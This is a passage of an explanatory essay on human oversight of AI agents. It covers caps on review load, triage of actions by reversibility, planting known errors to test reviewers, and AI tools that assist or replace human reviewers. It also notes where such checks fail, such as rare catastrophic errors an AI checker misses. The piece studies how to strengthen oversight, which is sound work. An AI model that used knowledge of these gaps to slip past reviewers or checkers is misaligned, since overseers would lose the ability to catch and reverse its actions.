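In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum number of reviews per person, per risk tier and per period. Organisations should track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the system. If the load exceeds the limit, organisations must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

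If a reviewer can assess ten high-risk actions an hour and the agents propose 15, a firm limit would make five wait. At the company in the developer study, changes went ahead with automated review instead. The fall in the testers' vigilance from 17% to 5% is a reason to set a firm limit, which protects the quality of review. But a limit also slows work down, so it may be hard to keep when competitors have none.

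The framework also uses reversibility to triage actions. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review any that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or low-confidence, or that affect outsiders. Reversibility is a practical guide to stakes because an organisation can often test it in advance, for example by restoring a backup. But somebody has to notice an error before undoing it, and a change becomes harder to undo once other work depends on it.

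Organisations should test reviewers by planting known errors among the real requests. They can also replay past cases that experts had plenty of time to assess, and compare the experts' judgements with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that people should keep making some decisions themselves to maintain their skills. Each recommendation addresses a known weakness, but nobody has measured how well they work together.

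### AI help for reviewers of high-stakes work

Supporters of tiering can point out that the alternative is often a tired user who approves 97% of requests, on Anthropic's figures, and that careful human review of every action is no longer realistic. Letting software handle the routine cases frees people for the important ones, and AI can help with those too. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search and summarise agents' records. For code, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present an AI reviewer as one safeguard among several.

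Better tools can raise the ceiling on detection, so the potential gain is large. In the worked example with a ceiling of 0.5, a better division of the reviewers' time prevented 8.6 units of harm. If AI help raised the ceiling to 0.75 for the ten high-stakes outputs, it would prevent another 12.4 units with no extra time.

Naito objects that a fallible AI checker itself needs checking. A person who approves an output because an unchecked AI cleared it is certifying something nobody has reviewed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. Bodkin and colleagues see no reason to accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding until developers can make a strong case that it is safe.

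Growth is another problem. In Naito's model, if the review load grows by 30% a year, permanently removing 95% of it gives reviewers 11.4 more years before the load exceeds their fixed capacity. At the pace in the developer study, where volume tripled in little more than a year, the same reduction would give them about three. More output can also mean more errors even if the AI improves. If a company triples its output and halves its error rate, the number of errors still rises by half.

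Organisations can partly answer the objection that nobody checks the AI checker by planting errors and auditing a random sample of the outputs it clears. These tests measure how often the AI misses common, recognisable errors, which may be all that a low-stakes tier requires. They can't show that the AI would catch a rare catastrophic error, or one that the auditors wouldn't recognise.

AI help with top-tier reviews is therefore most valuable when the reviewer can confirm it. A reviewer who reads that a command will delete three tables can check whether they are gone from the test copy of the database. A summary stating that an experiment is sound gives the reviewer nothing comparable to check.
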